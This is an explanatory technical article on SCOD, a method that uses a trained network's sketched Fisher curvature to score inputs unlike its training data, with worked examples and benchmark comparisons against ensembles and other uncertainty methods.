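# SCOD: using a trained neural network's curvature to detect inputs unlike its training data

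## The problem SCOD addresses and the ideas it builds on

SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection) is a method for adding a warning score to each prediction of a trained neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. SCOD leaves the weights unchanged, so the network still returns its usual prediction for each new input. SCOD's score should be low for inputs like the training examples and high for inputs unlike them. Apoorva Sharma and Marco Pavone of Stanford University and Navid Azizan of Stanford and MIT presented the method at the 2021 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*.

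SCOD was designed with robots and vehicles in mind, where software turns camera images into quantities such as a position and has to act on them in real time. To set it up, an engineer needs the network's architecture, its trained weights and its training data. SCOD works with any type of network, and its code repository wraps any model written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The training data is the requirement most likely to cause trouble, since people who download a trained network often get the weights without the data.

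### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OoD) input is one unlike the network's training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. They also describe two traffic signs that are both OoD for the network in a European car, though the car maker would treat them differently. One is a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions engineers designed the car for. The other is a rare European sign, which is within those conditions but appears in so few training images that the network may never have learned it.

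Ordinary training rewards correct outputs on the training examples and does not constrain outputs elsewhere. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that classifiers, which choose among a fixed list of labels, can become almost certain of a label for inputs far from their training data. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input. An input that moves outward in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the class scores change at constant rates. Unless two classes have identical slopes, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a trained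 network, the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities, so confidence approaches 100 per cent as the gap grows. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 10 gives 99.995 per cent.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are limited, although Hein and colleagues cite several reports of confident predictions on meaningless or unrelated pictures. Where the theorem does hold, a detector that only inspects the network's output cannot tell these distant inputs from familiar ones. Hein and colleagues address this by adding noise images to the training set and pushing the network towards equal probabilities on them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023)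 describes another remedy, which is to add an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data. Both remedies change the network, whereas SCOD is for people who must use the network as it is. However, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier's own lack of confidence identifies OoD inputs quite well on common image benchmarks.

Regression networks, which output a quantity instead of a label, give less indication of their uncertainty than classifiers do. They usually output a single value and learn by minimising squared error, which does not capture uncertainty (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*). For example, a network might estimate from a camera picture how far a taxiing aircraft has strayed from the runway centreline, after training only on pictures from clear mornings. Given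 a picture from a dark, wet evening, it might return 1.3 metres, with nothing to show whether that estimate is reliable.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train a network to output a variance as well as a mean, learning both together. This variance mostly reflects noise, the scatter in the quantity itself. Adults of the same height differ in weight, and more data won't make height determine weight. Epistemic uncertainty, which SCOD's score is meant to measure, comes from lack of data. A network trained only on adults has no basis for estimating a toddler's weight, but a few hundred toddlers in the training set would fix that. Without them, the variance it outputs for a toddler is extrapolated too, and is no better supported than the estimate.

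Azizan has publicly argued for models that can assess themselves, though in connection with work later than SCOD. In MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed* (2024), he said that "models that know when they are wrong are more useful". In December 2025, in MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems*, he added that language models with "the ability to know what they don’t know" can use more computation on the hardest problems and less on easy ones.

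### What counts as unlike, and how to grade a detector

Sharma, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient out-of-distribution detection for reliable deployment of DNNs*, describe three ways to define precisely what makes an input unlike the training data. One is to measure its distance from the training examples, which is intuitive but requires choosing a distance measure and keeping a copy of the training data during operation. Another is to model the probability distribution of the inputs and flag improbable ones, which is hard when each input is an image with thousands of pixels. The third is to ask which outputs are plausible for the input, given the training data. They call this functional uncertainty, and SCOD estimates it.

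Using functional uncertainty ties the score to the task. For example, a picture with a strange cloud above the runway is far from the training images and improbable under their distribution. But if the network's estimate of the aircraft's position hardly depends on the sky, functional uncertainty can stay low, which avoids a needless alarm.

To test a detector, researchers run it on a mixture of familiar and OoD inputs and check whether the OoD ones get higher scores. They usually measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OoD input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two OoD inputs score 0.4 and 0.9. The OoD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.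 A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For a regression network that outputs only a mean, Sharma and colleagues could do no better than give every input the same score. Every pair is then a tie, so the AUROC is also 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an engineer cannot use it to choose the score at which to stop the aircraft. A high AUROC on one set of OoD inputs also does not guarantee a high AUROC on another.

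### Many weight settings fit the same data

The Bayesian approach to epistemic uncertainty starts from the fact that training returns one setting of the weights, even though many others would have fitted the data just as well. The data determine the answer for a given input only when all of these settings give the same prediction.

Weights that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on other inputs, even in a model with only two weights. Let the prediction be f(x) = a + b·x, and let the training set contain a single example, x = 1 with target 2. Every pair of weights with a + b = 2 fits perfectly, including (a, b) = (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−5, 7). These three pairs all predict 2 at x = 1, but at x = 3 they predict 2, 6 and 16. Training would return only one of the pairs that fit, and the model would output a single number at x = 3, just as it does at x = 1, with no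 sign that other pairs disagree there.

In the general form, a prior p(w) states which weights w are plausible before any data arrive. The training data D turn it into a posterior p(w | D), concentrated on weights that fit. The prediction for a new input x is then an average over all weight settings, each counted according to its plausibility:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a real network. The most direct substitute is to train the network several times. In the deep ensemble designed by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, five networks start from different random weights and train on the full training set in different orders. They proposed this as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but it relies on the same fact, using five settings that fit the data to represent all the others. If each network outputs a mean and a noise variance, the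 ensemble's total variance is the average of the five noise variances plus the variance among the five means. The second term measures how much the networks disagree, and therefore epistemic uncertainty. In a test on 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, combining networks improved the uncertainty estimates most at a distance from the training points. The method requires five training runs, and every prediction requires running all five networks.

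Sampling and variational methods follow the formula more closely. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, moves through the space of weights and collects settings in proportion to their plausibility. Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions over the weights and find the member closest to the posterior. Both are usually carried out during training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe Bayesian networks as often harder to implement and slower to train than ordinary ones, and Sharma and colleagues set such methods aside because they do not generally apply to an already trained network.

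The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay brought to neural networks in 1992, does apply. It treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and works out how fast plausibility falls off around them. Near a smooth peak the logarithm of the posterior is roughly quadratic, and a distribution with a quadratic logarithm is a Gaussian, so a Gaussian centred on the trained weights takes the posterior's place. Curvature sets its width. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change of weights spoils the fit, and wide where the fit survives. If the prior is itself a Gaussian with variance ε² for each weight, the covariance matrix of the approximation is

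Σ = (H + I/ε²)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. All this takes one trained network. It also describes the surroundings of that one solution only, whereas the members of an ensemble can settle on solutions far apart.

### From derivatives to curvature

Sharma and colleagues replace the Hessian with a matrix that needs only first derivatives. Its raw material is the Jacobian, which records how strongly each output of the network responds to each weight at one input x:

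Jᵢⱼ(x) = ∂fᵢ(x) / ∂wⱼ

The Jacobian of a network with d outputs and N weights has d rows and N columns. For the two-weight model, it is the single row (1, x), which is (1, 1) at the training example and (1, 3) at x = 3.

A large response in the raw output need not mean a large change in the predicted distribution. Half a metre matters little if the noise is ten metres. The Fisher information matrix, or Fisher for short, takes this into account:

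F(x) = J(x)ᵀ F_out(x) J(x)

Here F_out is a small d × d matrix that measures how sensitive the predicted distribution is to the network's outputs. For regression with noise of variance 1 it is just the identity, and the Fisher becomes JᵀJ. For a small weight change dw, the number dwᵀF(x)dw approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, from the old prediction to the new one. (The textbook expansion has a factor of one half that Sharma and colleagues leave out. It scales every input alike, so it cannot alter their order.)

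The dataset Fisher is the average of these matrices over all M training inputs:

F_D = (1/M) · [F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(x_M)]

The Fisher information matrix, averaged over the training set, measures how much a weight change disturbs the network's predictions across that set. Multiplied by M, the number of training examples, it approximates a trained network's Hessian well enough to replace it in the Laplace formula. The Fisher requires derivatives that take less computation, and it never has negative curvature. The Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions if engineers stop training before it fully converges, as they often do, and no Gaussian exists with such curvature.

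In the two-weight model, the dataset Fisher is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in every position. Raising b by 1 and lowering a by 1 leaves the prediction at x = 1 unchanged but shifts the prediction at x = 3 by 2. With ε = 1, the Laplace formula gives a variance of 1 along this direction, the same as the prior variance. Along the direction that raises both weights equally, which the training example constrains, the variance drops to 1/3. In real networks, SCOD similarly gives a high score to an input whose prediction depends on weight changes that the training data do not constrain.

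The difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has N × N entries for a network with N weights. A network with a million weights, small by current standards, would need a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each, and the Laplace formula also requires the matrix's inverse. Earlier methods saved space by discarding entries. Some kept only the diagonal, which ignores every interaction between weights. In the two-weight model, both diagonal entries are 1, so every direction would appear equally well constrained, including the one that the data leave free. Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues (2018) kept a block for each layer and ignored interactions between layers. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) still lists computational demands as a drawback of curvature methods. SCOD keeps the interactions between layers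 and saves space by storing only the directions along which the dataset Fisher is largest.

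## How SCOD computes its score

SCOD's score for an input estimates how far the network's prediction would move if the weights shifted by amounts that the training data allow. The Laplace approximation supplies the range of shifts. With the dataset Fisher in place of the Hessian, its covariance matrix is

Σ = (M·F_D + I/ε²)⁻¹

where M is the number of training inputs and ε is the width of the prior on each weight. A preprint that Sharma and colleagues posted in February 2021 has different constants, equivalent to counting every training input twice. They changed them in the conference version.

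A fully Bayesian method would now average the network's predictions over this Gaussian, which usually means drawing many sets of weights and running the network with each. Sharma and colleagues skip the averaging. They define the score as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's prediction and the prediction after a random weight change dw drawn from the Gaussian. For small changes the divergence is approximately ½·dwᵀF(x)dw. They drop the constant ½, and the expectation of what remains has an exact formula:

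Unc(x) = E[dwᵀF(x)dw] = Tr(F(x)Σ)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula holds because dwᵀF(x)dw is a weighted sum of products dwᵢdwⱼ, and the average of each product is by definition the entry Σᵢⱼ. SCOD therefore doesn't need random sampling to score an input.

For regression with noise of variance 1, the score equals Tr(JΣJᵀ), the variance of the prediction when a linear approximation in the weights replaces the network. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) also classify SCOD this way in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*.

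### Total sensitivity minus what the data pin down

The N × N matrices F(x) and Σ are too large to handle directly, but each Fisher matrix is a product of thinner ones. For a single input, F(x) = LLᵀ, where L has N rows and only d columns, one for each output. The dataset Fisher can be written as

F_D = U diag(λ) Uᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in weight space, called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how much a step in that direction disturbs the predictions on the training set. The variance that Σ assigns to such a direction is 1/(Mλ + 1/ε²), which is the prior variance ε² reduced by the fraction λ/(λ + 1/(Mε²)). An algebraic rule called the Woodbury identity applies this reduction to all directions at once and turns the score into

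Unc(x) = ε²‖L‖² − ε²‖diag(√(λ/(λ + 1/(Mε²)))) UᵀL‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The term ε²‖L‖² is the total sensitivity of the prediction to the weights. The formula then subtracts the part of that sensitivity which the training data have pinned down. A direction with λ far above 1/(Mε²) counts as fully pinned down, and one with λ far below it hardly counts at all.

Before SCOD, Azizan, Farajtabar and colleagues developed a related method for training a network on a new task while preserving its performance on earlier ones, described in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019). The method stores the gradients of the network's predictions on earlier data and removes any component along them from each new training step. The remaining step is perpendicular to the stored gradients, so if it is small, it leaves the old predictions almost unchanged. They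 tested the method on five digit-recognition tasks, each with the image pixels shuffled in its own fixed way. After training on all five in turn, the network correctly classified 79.5 per cent of the first task's test images, compared with 60.6 per cent after ordinary training.

Orthogonal gradient descent learns new tasks by changing the weights in directions that barely affect the network's outputs on old data, whereas SCOD treats sensitivity to such changes as a sign that an input is unlike the training data. For orthogonal gradient descent, Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 individual gradients per task and suggested extracting their principal components as future work. SCOD does nearly the same thing, since for regression with unit noise the leading eigenvectors of the dataset Fisher are the main directions among the training gradients.

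### A worked example

In a simple example, a model with two weights has the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with noise of variance 1 and ε = 1, and all 100 training inputs are (1, 0). The Jacobian at an input is the input itself, so F_D has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. In the covariance Σ, w₁ then has variance 1/101, while w₂ has variance 1 because the data contain no information about it.

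| Input | Total sensitivity | Pinned down by the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), as in training | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.0099 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0.05) | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The model is equally sensitive to its weights at the training input (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input (0, 1), but (0, 1) scores about a hundred times higher. The input (0, 0.05) points in the same unfamiliar direction as (0, 1), but it scores below the training input because its gradient is short. The same is true of any input (0, t) with t between −0.099 and 0.099.

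The low score is justified in this model. The prediction at (0, 0.05) is 0.05·w₂, so it changes very little across the values of w₂ that are plausible under the prior. Still, an engineer who wants an alarm for every unfamiliar input would not get one here. Sharma and colleagues say that for a single-output regression network the score measures how orthogonal a new gradient is to the training gradients, but the score also depends on the new gradient's length. A low score can also mislead in a real network, because SCOD measures the gradient only at the trained weights, and a short gradient there does not guarantee that a larger change in the weights would have little effect on the prediction.

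### Keeping only k directions

The exact formula needs one column of U for every direction in which the training data constrain the weights. There can be up to M·d such directions, or N if that is smaller. Studies of neural network curvature have found that the eigenvalues fall off quickly, so SCOD keeps only the k largest.

Each direction that SCOD drops would have subtracted zero or more from the score, so dropping it can raise the score but never lower it. Sharma and colleagues consider this suitable for safety-critical uses, where too little confidence is better than too much. But it causes false alarms, because the error mainly affects familiar inputs. If SCOD dropped the only constrained direction in the two-weight example, the training input's score would rise from 0.0099 to 1, while the score of (0, 1) would stay at 1, making the two inputs indistinguishable.

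Sharma and colleagues also bound the error. Writing λ_k for the smallest eigenvalue kept, the overestimate is at most

ε²‖L‖² · (min(Md, N) − k) · ln(1 + Mε²λ_k)

This bound is useful only when λ_k is tiny. No score can exceed ε²‖L‖², so the bound is uninformative once the other two factors multiply to more than 1. If λ_k is as large as 1/(Mε²), the logarithm is 0.69, and dropping two directions is enough to make the bound uninformative. The same algebra shows that the overestimate is at most ε²‖L‖² times λ/(λ + 1/(Mε²)), where λ is the largest dropped eigenvalue. This limit is tighter, but it is also small only if the dropped eigenvalues are well below 1/(Mε²).

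Both the bound and the guarantee that SCOD never underestimates uncertainty assume exact eigenvectors. Sketching only approximates them, so SCOD can underestimate uncertainty when a computed direction is inaccurate. Suppose the direction in the two-weight example were computed as (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), an exaggerated error. SCOD would then subtract 0.36 × 0.99 from the score of (0, 1) and report about 0.64 instead of the correct value of 1.

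### Finding the directions in one pass

SCOD finds the k directions once, before the network goes into use. It uses a procedure from *Practical Sketching Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix Approximation* (Tropp, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2017). This procedure multiplies the large matrix by two random matrices, called Ω and Ψ here, and keeps only the much smaller products. Ω has r rows and Ψ has s rows, and the sketch budget is T = r + s.

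For each training input, the algorithm carries out these steps:

1. It runs the network forward to get the outputs.
2. It computes L with d backward passes, one per output. A backward pass is the procedure that training uses to compute derivatives.
3. It multiplies Ω by L, which gives a small r × d matrix, and multiplies the result by Lᵀ. It does the same with Ψ.
4. It divides both products by M, adds them to two running totals, Y and W, and discards L.

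Multiplying in the order shown in step 3 avoids storing an N × N matrix in memory. Because sketching is linear, the sketch of an average is the average of the sketches, so SCOD only needs to keep running totals.

At the end, Y contains random mixtures of the columns of F_D. These mixtures are weighted heavily towards the directions with large eigenvalues, so a set of perpendicular vectors spanning them captures most of the important directions in F_D. The algorithm then uses W to solve a small least-squares problem for how F_D acts within that span. It averages the result with its transpose to make it symmetric, computes the eigenvectors of a matrix with only 2r rows and columns, and keeps the top k.

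The recommended minimum budget is T = 6k + 4, with 2k + 1 rows for Ω and 4k + 3 for Ψ. With these sizes, the theorems of Tropp and colleagues imply that the expected error of the final rank-k matrix is at most five times that of the best possible rank-k matrix. Error is measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the approximation and those of the original matrix. This limits the error in the matrix as a whole, but not directly the error in any one input's score.

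The theorems also assume that Ω and Ψ consist of independent Gaussian random numbers. SCOD instead uses a more efficient construction, the subsampled randomized Fourier transform, which flips the signs of a vector's entries at random, applies a cosine transform and keeps a random selection of the results. Storing it takes T + 2N numbers instead of T·N. Tropp and colleagues report that such matrices work well in practice and often behave much like Gaussian ones, but the error bounds do not cover these matrices.

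The sketching method was designed for data that can be read only once. Its designers recommend other algorithms when several passes are possible, because the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. An engineer setting up SCOD normally has the training set on disk and could read it again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that more passes could improve the approximation, but they note that a single pass builds the sketch incrementally, which could allow new data to be added later.

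### What the sketch saves

The largest network in the original experiments estimates an aircraft's position while it taxis. It has N = 11,177,538 weights and d = 2 outputs, and Sharma and colleagues sketched its Fisher from 30,000 images with T = 46 and k = 7. The storage works out as follows, at four bytes per number:

| What is stored | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset Fisher, N × N | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 500 terabytes |
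| Exact factored form, N × Md | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 terabytes |
| Sketch, N × T | 514 million | 2.1 gigabytes |
| Directions kept for use, N × k | 78 million | 0.3 gigabytes |
| The network's own weights | 11 million | 0.04 gigabytes |

Sketching all 30,000 images took less than 30 minutes on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. SCOD's memory use no longer depends on the number of training inputs, but it still grows in proportion to the number of weights. At run time, the seven directions take seven times as much memory as the network.

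Scoring a new input requires a forward pass, d backward passes and a multiplication by the stored N × k matrix. SCOD weights the d outputs by the noise model before the backward passes, which then produce L directly, so it does not have to build the full Jacobian and weight it afterwards. For networks with very many outputs, Sharma and colleagues suggest estimating the Fisher from random samples of the output, though they used exact values in their experiments.

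### Choosing k, T and ε

Sharma and colleagues tested how the budget T and the rank k affect detection, using a network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten 2. The OoD inputs were 2s at angles outside the training range and rotated 5s. The tests used budgets of 64, 154, 304 and 604, and for each budget k ranged from 1 to 2(T − 1)/3, the largest rank the sketch can yield.

AUROC rose as k increased, with diminishing returns. For a given k, the budget T made little difference while k was below (T − 4)/6, which is the T = 6k + 4 rule solved for k. Above that value, AUROC began to level off and a larger budget helped. Sharma and colleagues recommend making T as large as memory allows and then setting k to at least (T − 4)/6. Their listed settings for the main comparisons use exactly k = (T − 4)/6.

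This study used a network with only 16,949 weights. The largest budget allowed k = 100 under the rule, whereas the aircraft network, with more than 600 times as many weights, was limited to k = 7. If more directions also help at that scale, memory is limiting SCOD's accuracy on large networks. Last-layers SCOD can ease this limit by reducing N, which leaves room for a larger T.

The prior scale ε mattered much less. In a sweep on the same task with T = 604 and k = 100, Sharma and colleagues found little change in AUROC unless ε was very small, and they set ε = 1 in all their experiments. Apart from multiplying every score by the same amount, ε enters only through the threshold 1/(Mε²). With 5,000 training inputs and ε = 1 that threshold is 0.0002, and they report that the top k eigenvalues are rarely close to it. The kept directions therefore count as almost fully pinned down whatever the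 exact value of ε, and the score is nearly

ε²(‖L‖² − ‖UᵀL‖²)

This is the squared length of the part of the gradient outside the kept directions. A very small ε raises the threshold above the eigenvalues, so the score depends only on the gradient's total length.

The same observation weakens the error bound. If the smallest kept eigenvalue is well above the threshold, as it usually seems to be, the bound exceeds the largest possible score. The case for using a small k then depends on measured AUROC, not the theory.

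### Confident classifiers can get low scores

The user must specify what kind of distribution the network's outputs describe, because this determines F_out. For regression with fixed noise, F_out is the same at every input, but for a classifier it depends on the prediction. A yes/no classifier outputs a number called a logit, which determines the probability p of "yes", and its F_out is p(1 − p).

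The score is proportional to this factor, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. For the same Jacobian, the confident prediction therefore gets a score about 250 times lower. This follows from the formula, though Sharma and colleagues do not present it as a finding. They say the score does not directly use the classifier's output uncertainty, but that uncertainty enters through F_out.

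The effect could be serious far from the training data, because Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers can become almost certain there. The logit's derivatives grow at most in proportion to distance, while p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, so the score eventually falls towards zero. For example, if a classifier has the logit w·x, a trained weight of w = 1 and a remaining variance of 1 in w, its score is x²p(1 − p). This is 0.197 at x = 1, 0.0045 at x = 10 and less than a millionth at x = 20.

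The small-change approximation causes this. At x = 10, lowering w by two standard deviations moves the logit from 10 to −10, turning a near-certain "yes" into a near-certain "no". The true divergence between those two predictions is about 10, but the quadratic approximation gives 0.009.

A variant that Sharma presented in slides in 2022 avoids this failure. Sharma and colleagues spread the remaining weight uncertainty over the logit, average the resulting probabilities, and use the entropy of the average as the score. Entropy is highest when the classes are equally likely. In the example at x = 10, averaging lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99995 to about 0.84, so the input registers as uncertain. But entropy is also high for familiar inputs that are ambiguous, such as a badly written digit, so this variant no longer isolates epistemic uncertainty.

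## How SCOD compares with ensembles and other Bayesian methods

Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with four other ways of scoring an input. Like SCOD, local ensembles and KFAC Laplace use curvature and work on a network that is already trained. A deep ensemble requires training several more networks. Output entropy needs only the network's prediction.

### How the rival scores work

The deep ensemble had five members, including the network that SCOD scored. The ensemble's score was the variance of the combined prediction for regression and the entropy of the averaged probabilities for classification.

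David Madras, James Atwood and Alexander D'Amour designed local ensembles to get a similar signal from one trained network. The method relies on weight changes that leave the training loss almost unchanged. It uses the Hessian to find the k directions in which the loss curves most, then removes the components along those directions from a new input's gradient. The score is the length of the remaining vector.

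KFAC Laplace, introduced by Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues, stores two small matrices for each layer, whose Kronecker product approximates that layer's curvature matrix. This curvature defines a Gaussian over the weights. To score an input, the method draws several sets of weights from the Gaussian, runs the network with each set, and takes the variance or entropy of the combined predictions. Sharma and colleagues found that the default settings often produced matrices that could not be inverted, so they tried a coarse range of settings on each task and kept the ones that did best on validation data. On the classification tasks, they had to shrink the Gaussian almost to a point at the trained weights to get accurate predictions.

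Output entropy takes a single forward pass. On the regression tasks it has nothing to measure, so its AUROC there is 0.5 by construction.

### Results on five tasks

The regression tasks were Wine and Rotated MNIST. In Wine, a network trained on red wines predicts a quality rating from chemical measurements, and white wines are the OoD inputs. In Rotated MNIST, a network estimates the angle of a handwritten 2.

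The other three tasks were classification. In Binary MNIST the network separated handwritten 0s from 1s, and in MNIST it sorted the digits 0 to 4. Both used the remaining digits and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as OoD inputs. For CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, Sharma and colleagues downloaded a trained network with about seven million weights. They sketched 5,000 training images from five of the classes and took OoD images from Tiny ImageNet, another photo collection.

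The table gives the AUROC from the February 2021 preprint, with the runtime per input in milliseconds in brackets.

| Task | SCOD | Last-layers SCOD | Deep ensemble | Local ensemble | KFAC Laplace | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.966 (1.2) | 0.963 (1.0) | 0.870 (2.0) | 0.933 (1.0) | 0.945 (6.2) | 0.500 (0.2) |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.909 (1.9) | 0.952 (1.2) | 0.788 (3.8) | 0.677 (1.7) | 0.779 (11.7) | 0.500 (0.5) |
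| Binary MNIST | 0.983 (1.7) | 0.985 (1.2) | 0.982 (3.3) | 0.974 (3.1) | 0.972 (9.6) | 0.972 (0.5) |
| MNIST | 0.963 (6.1) | 0.964 (4.3) | 0.965 (3.2) | 0.957 (6.3) | 0.957 (9.6) | 0.958 (0.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 (141) | 0.932 (57) | not tested | 0.919 (152) | 0.920 (840) | 0.922 (11) |

The main text of the conference version shows these comparisons only as plots. It lists two more OoD sets for CIFAR-10 than the preprint does, and the plot's scale extends to 0.95, above every CIFAR-10 value in the preprint, so Sharma and colleagues may have revised those values.

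SCOD's clearest advantage is in regression. On Rotated MNIST, SCOD beat the ensemble by 0.12, and last-layers SCOD beat the ensemble by 0.16. Both needed no extra training and took at most half the ensemble's runtime. On Wine, SCOD beat the ensemble by about 0.1.

In classification, output entropy already did well, which left much less room for improvement. All six methods were within 0.013 of each other on Binary MNIST and within 0.008 on MNIST. KFAC Laplace was within 0.002 of output entropy on all three classification tasks. This would be expected if its Gaussian had shrunk nearly to a point, because every network drawn from it would be almost identical to the original.

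On CIFAR-10, full SCOD did worse than output entropy and took thirteen times as long. Last-layers SCOD had an AUROC 0.010 higher than entropy's but took five times as long. Sharma and colleagues also computed the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects what share of the flagged inputs are really OoD as the alarm threshold is lowered. Entropy scored highest on this measure, with 0.917, compared with 0.905 for last-layers SCOD and 0.864 for full SCOD. An engineer with a similar classifier would have little reason to prefer SCOD.

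SCOD's runtime depends heavily on the number of outputs, since it needs a backward pass for each one. On binary MNIST, which has one output, SCOD took about half as long as the ensemble. On MNIST, which has five, SCOD took 6.1 milliseconds and the ensemble took 3.2. The ensemble's runtime barely changed, because it always runs five forward passes. At 11 milliseconds per pass, an ensemble for CIFAR-10 would take roughly 55 milliseconds, about the same as last-layers SCOD.

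### Why the last layers often do better

Last-layers SCOD computes gradients only for the final layers and treats all earlier weights as fixed. For the small networks, Sharma and colleagues included at least two layers, with at least one convolutional layer if the network had any. For CIFAR-10, they used the last 15 per cent of the layers.

The SCOD paper suggests that the early layers of an image network detect generic patterns, such as edges, that occur in almost any photograph. The gradients for those weights would then be of little use in telling whether an image is familiar, and adding them to the score would dilute the signal from later layers.

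Another explanation is that the same graphics card can hold a larger sketch when the sketch covers fewer weights. On CIFAR-10, the budget T rose from 76 to 184 and the rank k from 12 to 30. A larger sketch cannot explain the improvement on Rotated MNIST, where Sharma and colleagues kept the sketch the same size. But a sketch of the same size may still capture the weights' curvature more accurately when it has fewer of them to represent.

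To separate these effects, Sharma and colleagues fixed the sketch settings on the CIFAR-10 network and varied only the share of layers included. The best share depended on the OoD images. For Tiny ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), it was more than the final layer but less than the whole network. For the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of the sketch, the final layer alone worked best. However, the downloaded network had been trained on all ten classes, so these five were missing only from the data used to build the sketch.

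An engineer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like therefore cannot use this experiment to choose the right number of layers. Sharma and colleagues did not use it to choose theirs, so the last-layers results in the table were not tuned on the OoD sets.

### Limits of the original comparison

Four of the five networks have fewer than 17,000 weights. The researchers chose the OoD sets themselves, and some are easy to tell apart from the training data, such as clothing from digits. SCOD and local ensembles did not always use the same rank. On Wine, SCOD kept 100 directions and local ensembles kept 20.

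The error margins in the table, 0.005 or less for every AUROC, come from resampling the test inputs. They show how much the result depends on which images were in the test set, but not how much it would change if someone trained the network again. Retraining can cause far more variation. When Miani and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested SCOD against SVHN, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.07, while the margin on SCOD's CIFAR-10 result in the original comparison was 0.002. The gaps of 0.1 or more in regression could remain after retraining, but the order of methods on MNIST might change.

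### A retest under a tight memory limit

SCOD stores each of its k directions as a full-length vector. Miani and colleagues developed Sketched Lanczos to compress these directions. It builds on the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the large curvature matrix and makes each new vector perpendicular to the previous two. In exact arithmetic, this produces a set of perpendicular vectors that approximately covers the main curvature directions.

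On a computer, rounding errors soon make the vectors overlap. The usual cure is to compare each new vector with all earlier ones, which means keeping them all in memory. Sketched Lanczos instead does the following:

1. It computes the next Lanczos vector, keeping only the last three at full length.
2. It multiplies the vector by a random matrix that reduces it to s numbers, and stores only those.
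3. After k rounds, it makes the k short vectors perpendicular to one another.
4. For a new input, it compresses the gradient with the same random matrix and subtracts the part along the stored vectors from the gradient's total squared length.

This works because the random matrix approximately preserves lengths and angles. Miani and colleagues proved that making the vectors perpendicular after compression gives nearly the same result as doing it before. For a given accuracy, the required s grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. On their CIFAR-10 network of 272,378 weights, 81 compressed directions used about as much memory as three uncompressed ones.

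They then gave every method a budget of three times the network's weight count, except the diagonal method, which needs less. This budget allowed three directions for SCOD and three members for the deep ensemble. They repeated most of the tests with a budget of ten times the weight count.

| Training data | OoD data | SCOD, 3 directions | SCOD, 10 directions | Sketched Lanczos, budget of 3 | Ensemble of 3 |
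|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| CelebA (faces) | Food-101 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

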